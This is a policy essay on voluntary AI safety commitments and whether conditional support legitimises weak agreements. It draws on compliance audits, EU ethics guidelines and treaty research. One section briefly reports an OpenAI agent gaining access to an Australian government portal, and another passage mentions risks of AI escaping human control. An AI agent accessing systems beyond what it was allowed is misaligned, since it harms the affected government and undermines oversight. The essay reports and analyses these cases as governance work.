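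In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully met their commitments. In March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published policies, one of them only a draft by xAI. Four more companies had joined the commitments by then. Producing a framework was the easiest commitment to meet, but in November, nine months after the original deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories still had none, including all three Chinese signatories it identified.

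Some of the original sixteen signatories still hadn't published a full framework by the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June, reported that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no published framework and told Mistral to publish a full one.

A published framework can still be weak. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Most companies scored close to zero on plans to discover unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

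Low scores were to be expected, because frontier AI is a young industry and the researchers compared it with industries that have decades of experience. They also scored only what companies had written, and a company could follow a vague framework conscientiously or ignore a detailed one. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already done. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

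The Seoul text requires companies to set thresholds at which risks become intolerable and adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues found that companies often defined their thresholds with words like "severe" and "acceptable", without measurable conditions, so an outsider can't tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and covers much more than the Seoul commitments. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

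Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Two of the indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute's projects, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights, because their customers can add their own safeguards. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but a company can release its weights and still publish a safety framework.

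### What companies delivered on the White House commitments

The most detailed study of the White House commitments is by Wang and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and applied them to all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point on a question only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

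The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit only 17%.

A company that scored zero in the study may still have kept its promise. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and a company might have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. The study therefore partly measures transparency. Its scores can also be too high. The best average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but several companies got their points because they make neither.

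Two researchers scored every question separately and at first disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgments. They blamed much of this on vague wording in the commitments. If two careful people with the same documents can disagree about whether a company has kept a promise, its critics and its lawyers probably will too.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Peer pressure could explain the gap, since the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members are also the largest developers and mostly signed early, so they may have had more staff and more time to document their work. The study also doesn't show whether companies did anything because of their promises. Every company had reported on its models' capabilities, for example, but these reports also serve as advertising, so companies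 might have published them anyway.

| Audit | What it covered | Method | Results | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' White House commitments, to December 2024 | 30 yes-or-no questions, using companies' own documents | Average 53%, range 13% to 83% | Security of model weights |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks published after Seoul | 65 weighted criteria applied to the text | Median 18%, range 8% to 34% | Unknown risks and risk tolerance |
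| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies' safety practices, to June 2026 | 37 indicators, grades from 7 reviewers | C+ to F | Plans for existential risks, with no grade above D+ |

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a system for reporting on it. Companies that choose to take part answer the same questions about how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online. About twenty organisations took part in the first round.

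The questionnaire's common questions are an improvement because readers can compare the answers directly and notice which ones are evasive or missing. Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of documents to find out what companies had done, and they note that companies often make such documents hard to find or take them down.

The OECD doesn't check whether companies' answers under the Hiroshima reporting framework are true, and a company with something to hide can decline to take part. The framework gives outsiders information but doesn't make anyone responsible for judging it. The Future of Life Institute includes Hiroshima reporting among its indicators, which gives companies a small reputational reason to take part.

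### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason was that a company that stops alone may lose ground to less careful rivals.

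Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, which have no exception for competition. In the words of the UK government's announcement, signatories promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds. On a plain reading, a company that carried on because a rival was close behind would break that promise.

Anthropic could defend itself by pointing out that the Seoul text also says companies' approaches to the commitments "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. This clause covers the paragraph that contains the promise to stop. The defence seems weak to me, because the clause lets companies change how they meet the agreed outcomes, and deciding not to stop is more than a change of method. But changing a policy is different from acting on it, and Anthropic would clearly break the Seoul promise only if it developed or deployed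 a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds. Anthropic sets those thresholds and assesses the risks itself.

Nobody has the authority to settle the question. Britain and South Korea announced the commitments, but the text doesn't allow them to rule on a breach or require them to respond to one. Critics could compare the two documents and complain, as the Future of Life Institute did when it urged Anthropic to reverse the change. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges.

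Withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping it on paper with no intention of honouring it. But a promise to stop is supposed to withstand competition, even though a company that stopped alone might achieve little. If every leading company makes its pause depend on its competitors, none will stop first. Stelling and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that companies measuring risk relative to competitors could all weaken their standards together. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, but haven't defined what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

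### OpenAI's delay in telling Australia

In 2026, one of OpenAI's agents, an AI system that acts on its own, gained access to an Australian government portal. Australia's problem was a lack of information, because OpenAI delayed telling the government about the access.

The Seoul commitments would not have helped Australia much. They don't require a company to warn the victim of an incident. Under them, companies should share sensitive details with trusted bodies, including their "home governments", but the commitments define a home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, which for OpenAI is the United States. Australia could complain about the delay, but it couldn't cite a clause that OpenAI had broken.

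California's rules on reporting incidents don't give a foreign government the right to a warning. Australia has its own courts, police and regulators, but they can't investigate an intrusion they don't know about.

In 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention that requires a country with a nuclear accident to notify other countries that the radiation may reach, whether or not those countries host reactors or helped write the rules. This is a good precedent for an AI agreement, which could require companies to tell affected governments about an incident within a fixed number of hours, even in countries where the companies have no office.

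### The minimum to ask for

Outsiders can compare the promises in the Seoul and White House commitments with published evidence, and the Hiroshima framework made some of that evidence easier to find. None of the three gave outsiders the right to demand a missing document or an explanation. Even governments have had trouble getting promised access. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let Britain's AI safety institute test models before release. Politico later reported that three had yet to provide access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

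A state or company that is considering an agreement should therefore ask for at least the following:

1. **A public record.** The sponsors publish the dated text, the list of signatories and every later change. If a signatory wants to weaken its own policy, it gives notice and reasons before the change takes effect.
2. **A report on each promise.** Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish one six months after making their commitments, saying what they have done about each. It should also identify what they did only because of the agreement.
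3. **An outside reviewer.** Somebody independent checks the report and publishes a summary. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a reviewer could grade each commitment directly or first turn it into specific controls. Controls are easier to check. A promise to protect model weights, for example, could become a monthly review of who has access to them.
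4. **A recipient for secrets.** The text names who sees what the public can't, and it requires signatories to warn affected governments of serious incidents by a fixed deadline.
5. **Protection for staff.** Employees may report a broken promise to the reviewer, and signatories agree not to use confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to stop them.
6. **A consequence.** If a signatory misses a report or refuses to answer the reviewer, the sponsors say so publicly and, after a fixed period, remove it from the list.

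A voluntary agreement can include all of these without becoming a treaty. Sponsors will probably resist the last one, a procedure for removing signatories, the most, because removing a famous company makes their agreement look weaker. They should settle this procedure before anyone signs, when they don't yet know which company it will affect.

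## Whether conditional support legitimises a flawed process

Sponsors will often offer a ministry an agreement with only some of these safeguards. The ministry can refuse to sign, or it can sign and say publicly what it wants changed. Many campaigners regard the second option as a trap, because the sponsors benefit from the signature immediately but may not consider the ministry's requests until later, if at all.

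### The objection, premise by premise

The objection is easier to assess when it is set out as an argument:

1. When someone respected supports a flawed process, people think better of the process, even if the support comes with conditions.
2. When people think better of a process, they press less hard for a stronger one.
3. Sponsors and the public soon forget the conditions, so the supporter never gets what it asked for.
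4. It is wrong to make a stronger process less likely without getting enough in return.

Therefore, respected states, companies and people should not support flawed processes, even conditionally.

The first three premises are empirical, and they may be true of one agreement and false of another. The fourth is moral. Few people would reject it, but those who accept it could disagree a great deal about what counts as enough. The argument also assumes that a stronger process is achievable. If it isn't, losing some of the pressure for it matters much less, so the objection depends on the same comparison with realistic alternatives that Buchanan and Keohane require.

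Ethics washing is the deliberate version of what the objection describes. Wagner argues in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* that talk of ethics can be used to get around the law. But the objection doesn't depend on bad faith. A host government may sincerely want a strong agreement, launch a weak one with prominent endorsers, and find that nobody still wants to negotiate the next one.

### The EU's missing red lines

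In the best-known example, the European Commission appointed 52 experts in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the two men held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

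None of these was a red line in the final text of April 2019. Metzinger said that industry representatives had pressed the group to delete that term and the word "non-negotiable", and the guidelines refer instead to "concerns" and "tensions". Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies and three from lobbying associations, together half of the group, compared with four experts in ethics.

Metzinger still gave the guidelines qualified support. In an op-ed, extracts of which are in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. He accused companies of running ethics debates to delay or prevent laws. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported his appeal to universities to take control of the debate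 from the industry.

Others involved saw it differently. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who ran the lobby group DigitalEurope and was one of the 52, said the work had been balanced and that Europe had to avoid both misuse of AI and damage to innovation. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI* also quotes a Microsoft official who had praised the group for choosing "concerns" over "red lines" in its public draft. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, presents the guidelines as one stage in continuing progress towards proper governance, though she coordinated the group and so had some reason to be hopeful. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, backed Metzinger's account, but he had helped Metzinger write passages that the group rejected, so he isn't a neutral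 witness either.

One detail supports the second premise. The group also had to recommend laws and investments, but it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late. Work on ethics therefore displaced work on regulation for several months, although the later history of EU law suggests that the delay didn't last.

Metzinger stayed in the group and was still dissatisfied a year later. After the Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020 without waiting for the group's final results, he and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf", which seems to concede the objection. But their article, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, also praised the Commission's plan to make companies prove that high-risk systems met the rules before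 selling them in Europe, the kind of legal duty that ethics washing is supposed to prevent.

### Access Now and the Partnership on AI

The digital rights group Access Now left a flawed process when it resigned from the Partnership on AI, about a year after joining. Large technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016, and it brings companies and non-profit organisations together to work out good practice. Access Now had joined in the hope of influencing companies from inside. Access Now's *Artificial intelligence* records that, by the time it joined, the group had made clear that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

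Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. In its letter, it said that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other tools of mass surveillance, which it said the Partnership would never support because its members disagreed too much.

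Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing an industry takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She pointed to companies such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a competition to detect deepfakes. She also said work on fairness and transparency had influenced other members but would not name them, so outsiders could not check the claim. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

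VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) contains evidence on both sides. The Partnership published its list of members but rarely revealed which of them had contributed to a particular policy paper. A human rights group's name could therefore add weight to a position the group had opposed or never seen, much as the first premise implies. But the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, led or supported campaigns to ban facial recognition, so membership evidently hadn't made them press less hard. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to US police in June 2020, but this was during mass street protests.

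### Three replies

Defenders of conditional support usually argue first that improving the text requires taking part in the process. Klöver and Fanta found the EU guidelines remarkably concrete in places, such as where they ask developers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before building it. The members who worked on those passages can fairly claim some credit. But insiders are poor judges of their own influence, because they remember the changes they made and can't see what the agreement might have been without them.

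Another argument for conditional support is that refusing may leave everyone with no agreement at all. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. A ministry that refused a weak text to get an enforceable one from those two governments would probably end up with neither. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is more hopeful. He told Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an agreement, since each wants the others to follow rules. If he is right, the deadlock could end, and it would be worth continuing to press for a stronger text.

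The strongest reply concerns the threat to leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Complaints carry more weight when the organisation believes the complainer might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most leave first and nobody remains to complain.

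Hirschman also described how voice fails without exit. Some officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues let them make their case at meetings and then discounted it, because everyone knew what they would say and that they would not resign. A ministry that signs every AI declaration with the same reservations is likely to have them discounted for the same reason.

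Two members of the EU group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, did threaten to leave, although not over the red lines. They said they would withdraw unless the group removed a section that Metzinger and others had drafted on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming intelligent enough to escape human control. The final text only hinted at these risks in a footnote. It's impossible to know how much the threat contributed, but both members were well known, asked for a specific change, and made the threat before the text was final. Access Now, by contrast, made no demands in its letter, since it had already given up on the Partnership and demands would have been pointless.

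Campaigners sometimes urge insiders to threaten to resign. Accountable Tech's *Advocacy groups release open letter urging Facebook Oversight Board members* (2020) reproduces a letter that told members of Facebook's new oversight board to demand real authority or publicly step down. The board wasn't yet operating, and this was probably the best time for members to make that demand, because Facebook needed their reputations most at the start.

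The objection that conditional support legitimises a flawed process assumes that a respected supporter makes people think better of the process. If so, losing that supporter should make people think worse of it, and sponsors will make concessions to prevent that. Anyone who accepts the assumption should therefore also accept that respected supporters have leverage. Most of that leverage disappears after the launch, though, and a supporter that has never declined to join an initiative or withdrawn from one may have little to begin with.

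### Contributing to a wrong and limiting it

Even a supporter with leverage may worry about becoming complicit in wrongdoing. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as knowingly contributing to someone else's wrong. Complicity falls short of full partnership in the wrong. It also differs from tolerating the wrong or associating with wrongdoers, since people can do either without contributing to it.

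Lepora and Goodin think complicity always counts against an act but can be outweighed. How much it counts depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution helps, how freely and knowingly the person makes it, and whether they share the wrongdoer's purpose. One of their cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. People who had organised the killing controlled the camps and diverted aid. Doctors who worked there saved lives but also helped murderers keep power. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left in late 1994, while other sections stayed for a time.

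The doctors faced a dilemma because they were contributing to a wrong and limiting its effects at once, and had to decide which mattered more. Signing a weak AI agreement can pose the same dilemma on a much smaller scale. A weak declaration isn't usually a wrong in itself, but using it to block protection that people would otherwise have had may be. A signatory contributes to that wrong if its name makes the blocking easier, and limits it if signing gets a clause into the text that gives people some of that protection.

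Metzinger did fairly well by these standards. He knew about the problem, which counts against him, but he was one of 52 members, didn't share the aim of delay, and criticised the result in a newspaper as soon as it appeared. A company that signs a similar text in the hope of postponing a law does share that aim, and has much less excuse. These judgements depend on whether weak agreements make stronger ones less likely, which is an empirical question.

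### Do endorsements change what people believe?

Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg tested something close to the first premise in *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021). They ran a survey experiment with almost 10,000 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some participants read praise or criticism of an international body such as the UN or the World Trade Organization, and all participants then rated their confidence in it. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than messages from the bodies themselves.

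So endorsements by outsiders seem to matter, but criticism had more effect than praise. A government that signs a declaration and forcefully explains what is wrong with it could therefore leave people thinking less of the process than if it had stayed silent. The experiment measured answers given just after reading a single message, and most people have firmer views about the UN than about an AI declaration they have never heard of. The result is still a reason to doubt that conditional and unconditional support lend the same legitimacy. The prominence of the criticism also matters, because people will hear only the praise if newspapers report the signature while the reservations are buried on the ministry's website.

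### Do weak promises reduce the pressure for strong ones?

The most direct evidence on the second premise is from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments in which they described companies' voluntary programmes to voters, activists and government officials and asked about their support for stricter regulation. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tough rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

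That last finding is a problem for AI because an agreement must cover all the leading developers to work, but wide coverage also makes a voluntary text most effective at reducing demand for a law. However, the participants were responding to descriptions in a survey, and an official who is less keen on regulation in an experiment may still vote for it after a disaster.

Companies may also use membership of a weak scheme as a substitute for better conduct. The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Members must report on their progress every year, and the UN has removed thousands for failing to do so, but nobody systematically checks whether the reports are true.

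In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared members of the UN Global Compact (blue is the UN's colour) with nonmembers, among nearly 3,000 US firms from 2000 to 2010. They used ratings of human rights and environmental performance, and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. Members did worse than nonmembers on the costly, fundamental aspects of performance and improved only on the more superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash concluded that the lack of monitoring let members enjoy the goodwill of membership without making expensive changes.

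This is bad news for voluntary AI commitments, but it concerns only the conduct of members. The study didn't test whether the Compact delayed any law, and it covers only American firms. Firms that expect trouble may also be keener to join, and statistical corrections can't fully remove that problem. The finding doesn't mean that companies should never join. Any AI agreement should remove companies that don't report, but that isn't enough if nobody reads the reports critically.

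### What human rights treaties did

Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) is the classic study of states that ratify treaties and don't comply with them. She used data on 166 countries over nearly 40 years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't. But once she controlled for other differences between countries, ratification was mostly not associated with better practices, and in several cases it was associated with worse ones.

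Hathaway's explanation is close to the legitimation objection. Ratifying a treaty lets a government declare its support for human rights, and other governments reward the declaration. Since hardly anyone checks or enforces the treaty, the government doesn't have to do anything more, and ratification may relieve pressure for real change. But Hathaway allowed that treaties might do good slowly, in ways her data could not detect, and she didn't recommend abandoning them.

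Later researchers disagreed, partly about the data. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied in 2003 that countries which join treaties may become more open, so outsiders record more abuses even if no more occur. Christopher Fariss pointed out in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors now look harder and count more acts as torture than they did in 1980, so a country can improve while its score stays the same. After adjusting the scores for this, he found that countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture treated people better than those that hadn't. The dispute continues because David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov have questioned his adjustment.

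Eric Neumayer found in 2005 that ratifying human rights treaties was more often beneficial in more democratic countries and in those with stronger civil society groups. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons found the clearest benefits in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People there had more reason to demand their rights than people in stable democracies and, unlike people in dictatorships, could cite the treaty in court and in politics with some chance of success.

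If Simmons is right, a weak promise is more useful in a country where people can press the government to keep it. A promise to require independent testing might help a parliamentary committee in Oslo or a journalist in Nairobi, but it might be useless under a regime that jails such people. AI declarations are weaker than these treaties, which are at least legally binding, so they are likely to bring smaller benefits. The rewards for signing are also likely to be smaller, because few governments will gain much from a declaration that most voters haven't noticed.

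### High compliance may mean little

Sponsors often answer the objection by pointing out that signatories have complied. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explained why compliance proves less than it seems to. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states obey most treaties, usually without penalties, and concluded that penalties were largely unnecessary.

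Downs and his colleagues objected that states choose which treaties to make. They may comply with a treaty because it is shallow, requiring little more than they would have done anyway. A signatory can gain more by breaking a deeper agreement, so deeper agreements need penalties that shallow ones don't.

Suppose ten AI companies each spend 2% of their budgets on safety. If an agreement requires 2%, all ten comply and nothing changes. If another requires 10%, and six comply while the other four stay at 2%, average spending more than triples to 6.8%, although four companies have broken their commitment. Someone who looked only at compliance would choose the 2% agreement.

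Compliance rates alone can't show whether an agreement deserves praise or blame. Every company may keep a promise because it required no change in behaviour, and companies' patchy record on their Seoul commitments is partly a result of those commitments requiring some change. It is hard to measure how much an agreement changes behaviour, though, because nobody can observe what signatories would have done without it. The 1996 article uses examples and a model to warn against inferring success from compliance, but it doesn't establish that all well-kept agreements change little.

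### From Vienna to Montreal

People who think weak agreements lead to strong ones often cite the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which governments adopted in March 1985. It committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information, but it didn't require anyone to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damage ozone. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out these CFCs entirely.

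The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted the 1985 Vienna Convention to include controls on CFCs, but they couldn't agree with the European Community, which preferred a different kind of limit. They accepted a weak Convention, but also obtained a resolution that asked the UN Environment Programme to restart negotiations on a protocol, which governments would sign in 1987 if possible. Their support was effectively conditional. The condition had a target date and an organisation responsible for pursuing it, and governments signed the protocol in 1987.

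Several other things happened in those thirty months. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, two months after the Convention. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, publicly supported international limits in 1986. Members of the US Congress threatened trade restrictions against countries that didn't act. The Convention wasn't in force when governments signed the Protocol, so any help it gave came from the talks and the timetable it set up.

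Climate negotiators copied the design with much less success. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and, in 1997, a protocol that limited rich countries' emissions. The United States never ratified the protocol, and global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. Citing only Montreal therefore means choosing the best case. A framework treaty can lead to stronger rules, but governments can also meet under one for decades while the problem gets worse.

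An agreement on frontier AI would have some of the advantages that the ozone agreement had, above all a small number of producers. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, while a developer that holds back its best model has nothing comparable to sell instead.

### Have AI declarations grown stronger?

Critics have made the legitimation objection to nearly every AI summit. The Guardian's *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth* complained that the main results of Bletchley had no force and gave powerful corporations a privileged seat in the debate on regulation. *Who Can Break the AI Safety Deadlock?* (2026), a Bloomberg column reposted by QOSHE, described the New Delhi declaration as language that dozens of countries could sign "without changing a thing". The essay *Why a decade of AI safety promises keep failing to bite* (2026) appeared in VicNews in October, a few days after the White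 House Accord.

The title is a fair summary of how voluntary promises have fared, but the promises have varied. At Bletchley in 2023, governments mostly recognised risks and agreed to support research. Six months later in Seoul, companies went much further and promised to stop work on models whose risks they could not control. The Paris summit statement of February 2025 was weaker, because it was mainly about inclusion and sustainability and added no comparable promise on frontier models. The Call for Control of September 2026 went further than any of its predecessors by demanding mandatory testing, but its signatories are not obliged to introduce it.

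There is also little sign that one summit follows up on the last. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union set out to propose thresholds for severe AI risks before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained none, and no one had to explain why. A government that had signed in Seoul because of the work on thresholds would have found the third premise true within nine months. Like the negotiators in Vienna, the ministers had a deadline, but the next host had other priorities and no permanent organisation was in charge of the work.

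Axios reported in July 2026 that the system of voluntary company promises was also weakening before governments had put a lasting alternative in place. This is the worst sequence for anyone worried that support legitimises a flawed process, because the promises may have reassured legislators for two or three years and then stopped protecting anybody.

### From promises to law

Some voluntary texts have nevertheless become law. The EU expert group published its second report in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. *An EU Approach to AI*, by Ní Cheallacháin, says the report offered a broad vision for a regulatory and financial framework. In 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would ban some applications. The final Act of 2024 refers to the 2019 guidelines in its preamble, and its bans have applied since February 2025. The table shows what became of the four red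 lines.

| Red line that Metzinger and Bergmann proposed | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military systems |
| Scoring of citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Automated identification by face | Banned for live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that hides what it is | Allowed, but people must generally be told that they are dealing with AI |

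Metzinger lost the argument in 2019, but five years later he had won a good part of it. This doesn't prove that the guidelines helped, because Ursula von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI before she became president of the Commission, and the European Parliament pushed for wider bans. But it is hard to argue that the guidelines prevented regulation, since the EU went on to pass the world's most extensive AI law.

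Voluntary commitments came closer to replacing legal requirements for the most capable models. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of statutory rules. They suggested basing the codes on the G7's Hiroshima principles, which governments had published less than three weeks earlier. This was an almost pure case of displacement, because the three countries used a new voluntary text to argue against a law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) concluded at about that time that lobbying by technology companies had largely kept requirements for such models out of the Act. The Parliament insisted on requirements, however, and the final Act contains some.

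US federal results have been less durable. Three months after the first White House commitments of July 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report the results of safety tests on their largest models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California had more success with its frontier AI law, passed in September 2025, which requires companies to publish safety frameworks. According to the law's opening findings, leading companies had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them were reporting well enough. Legislators could see from this voluntary practice that the requirement was feasible, and its failures gave them a reason to impose it.

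Australia signed international texts on AI and then retreated from binding rules at home. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and spent two and a half years consulting on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The consultation found existing laws inadequate, but the government then dropped the proposal almost without explanation and relied on those laws, according to IDM's *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*. The article connects the change with a cabinet reshuffle in May 2025 and mentions no international declaration, although the sequence suggests that signing may have displaced domestic regulation. In November 2026, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed new AI safety mandates, on which The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) gathers academics' comments. Any reduction in pressure for binding rules that resulted from signing at Bletchley was therefore temporary.

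### When the objection holds

The objection is strongest when a binding rule is close to being adopted and its opponents can offer the voluntary text as a substitute. A government that praised the Hiroshima principles in November 2023 without adding that it still wanted statutory rules in the AI Act was helping opponents of those rules, whether it meant to or not. The danger is greater if the whole industry has signed, because legislators can then convince themselves that the problem is being handled.

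The objection that conditional support legitimises a flawed process also holds for supporters who will never leave and who criticise only in private. Sponsors have no reason to meet their conditions, and the public sees only the signature. A condition with no deadline, or with a deadline but nobody responsible for meeting it, deserves little more confidence, as the missing thresholds of 2025 suggest.

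The objection fails when no stronger agreement is likely soon and the weak one gives somebody a new tool, such as a published promise that a court, a parliament or a newspaper can use. It fails even more clearly if the text starts the next negotiation, with a deadline and an organisation to run it, as happened in Vienna. A supporter that states its criticisms as prominently as its support, and has walked away before, probably adds less undeserved legitimacy than the objection assumes.

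Many AI declarations fall between these cases. Chatham House is probably right that the two leading powers won't accept an enforceable agreement at the moment, so refusing to sign an international text rarely prevents a better treaty. But a voluntary text can weaken national and regional laws, several of which are under negotiation at any time. A government with its own AI bill before parliament therefore has more reason to worry about legitimising a flawed process than one without, though it can remove much of that worry by passing the bill.

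## Choosing between signing, setting conditions and refusing

Once a government or company has decided how much it worries about legitimising a flawed process, it still has to choose a response. Besides signing or refusing, it has several other options, some of which win more concessions from the sponsors.

### The range of responses

| Response | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full signature | Supporting the whole text without comment | Gives up most bargaining power, and shares the blame for weak clauses |
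| Signature with an interpretive statement | Signing, and publishing how one reads a disputed clause | Other signatories may ignore the reading or publish the opposite one |
| Partial signature | Accepting some chapters or commitments but not others | Loses the benefits of the rest, and sponsors may not allow it |
| Support on named conditions | Promising to sign if the sponsors make stated changes | Ends up outside if they refuse, or loses credibility by signing anyway |
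| Attending without signing | Joining the talks but promising nothing | Lends the event some prestige and gets little credit |
| Joining later | Waiting to see how the first signatories behave | Accepts rules that others wrote |
| Refusal with reasons | Staying out and explaining why | Loses whatever the members share, and may look obstructive |
| Withdrawal | Signing and later removing one's name | Strains relations, and uses up a threat that works only once |

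An interpretive statement is useful when people can read a clause in two ways. Suppose a declaration calls for "timely" reports of AI incidents. A government could sign it and announce that it takes "timely" to mean within 72 hours. Unlike a reservation to a treaty, this statement doesn't exclude any part of the agreement, and it gives critics a clearer standard for judging that government. But a signatory can also use such a statement to weaken a promise, for instance by announcing that "timely" means once a year.

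Attending without signing keeps a government's options open. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the remote meeting that launched the Paris Call in November 2026. Libnanews reports that she called for more exchanges between countries on assessing risks, but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The day after the meeting, NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reported an early list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office, and Japan was not on it. If Japan had signed, her remark would have served as an interpretive statement.

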